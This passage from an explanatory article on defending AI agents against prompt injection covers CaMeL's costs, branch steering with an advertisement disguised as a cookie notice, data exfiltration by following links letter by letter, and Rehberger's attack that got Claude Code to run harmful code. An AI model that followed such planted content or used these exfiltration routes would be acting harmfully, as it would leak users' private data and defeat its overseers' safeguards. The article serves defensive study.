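*AttriGuard* (2026) and *ToolFence* (2026) measured how long AgentDojo tasks took on average:

| Test | Model | No defence | CaMeL | Increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *AttriGuard* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 s | 165.5 s | 14 times |
| *AttriGuard* | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.2 s | 105.4 s | 7 times |
| *ToolFence* | Qwen3-max | 6.3 s | 81.7 s | 13 times |

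*AgentSys*, *AttriGuard* and *ToolFence* each propose a competing defence, so their researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL to perform at its best. *ToolFence* attributes the delay to repeated model calls for writing code and running it under restrictions.

Estimates of token use also differ. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task with GPT-4o needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The averages in *AttriGuard* for Gemini 2.5 Flash work out to about 11 times for input and 28 times for output. A few tasks with many retries can raise an average without affecting the median, which may explain part of the gap. An employer that processes CVs overnight could accept such delays more easily than someone waiting for a chat assistant.

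### Plans that depend on what the documents say

CaMeL's planner never reads the documents, so it cannot plan steps that only a document contains. If a user asks an assistant to configure a coffee machine by following its manual, the planner has to write the program without knowing the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of dual-model designs. The same limitation applies to Fides, a related system that plans one action at a time but hides tool results from the planner.

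Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by viewing its screen. Such an agent normally checks the screen after each click to choose its next action. In their version, the planner writes the whole program in advance, with branches for anticipated situations, and a quarantined model identifies which situation applies from the screen. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

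On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to its program but could influence which branch it took, which the researchers call branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The quarantined model classifies it as a cookie notice, the program follows the branch already planned for dismissing one, and the agent clicks the advertisement.

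Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's security policies because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Sending an email is easier to control because the recipient is a separate value that a policy can check.

Choi and colleagues argue that dual-model designs also do not prevent an attacker from forging trusted data within a single record. The recruitment assistant can avoid this if ordinary software gives the reader model only the CV and adds the recruiter's notes afterwards.

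### Minimal permissions

Whatever pattern a developer uses, an assistant can do less harm if it has access only to what the task requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an assistant acting for a user have no more access than that user. Their booking assistant has even less. It can check when the user is free but cannot read the descriptions of calendar events, where strangers could place instructions. A developer could likewise limit the recruitment assistant to reading the CV folder and sending the standard invitation.

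Narrow permissions can still be harmful in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that may use only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Both are harmless for sorting a folder, but an attacker who steers the assistant could use them to find private files and move them to a public network drive. The Claude Cowork leak similarly went through an address that the restrictions allowed.

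Willison describes another gap, which Ayush Paul found in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. To stop Claude from putting private data into a web address, Anthropic let the tool open only addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out information about the user by following one link after another. Each choice among 26 links transmits at most 4.7 bits, but repeated choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

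Willison generally advises looking for what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An assistant with all three can leak data, and removing any one prevents the leak. He thinks the ability to send data out is the easiest to remove without making the assistant much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests. An assistant can give a CV the wrong score without sending data out, so this approach would not prevent that.

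### Human approval

Many assistants ask a person for approval before they send, delete or run something. In 2023 Willison predicted that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic published evidence for this in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most plans of its coding assistant, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier decides which commands may run without the user's approval.

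According to Willison, the test involved 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. People in a paid test may take less care than they would with their own files, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its classifier did better. Even so, a refusal rate this low makes user approval a weak final safeguard.

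Replacing the person with a classifier also leaves some risk. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a success rate of about 0.4%. The uncertainty is larger because each scenario was attempted ten times, and those attempts are not fully independent.

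Later that month, Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that led Claude Code to run harmful code from a downloaded archive. He said it worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the problem and issued a command to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, since the model had not followed planted instructions. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in an isolated environment, with restricted network access and no passwords or access keys within reach.

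Approval also fails when the request does not show what the attacker changed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email with private data written in invisible characters, which even an attentive user would miss. Reviewing a message through a voice assistant is even harder.

An application can make approval more useful by asking for it rarely and showing the details needed to decide. If the address for an invitation matches the applicant's registration, the recruitment assistant could send the invitation without asking. If it doesn't match, the assistant could show the recruiter both addresses and explain that one came from the CV.
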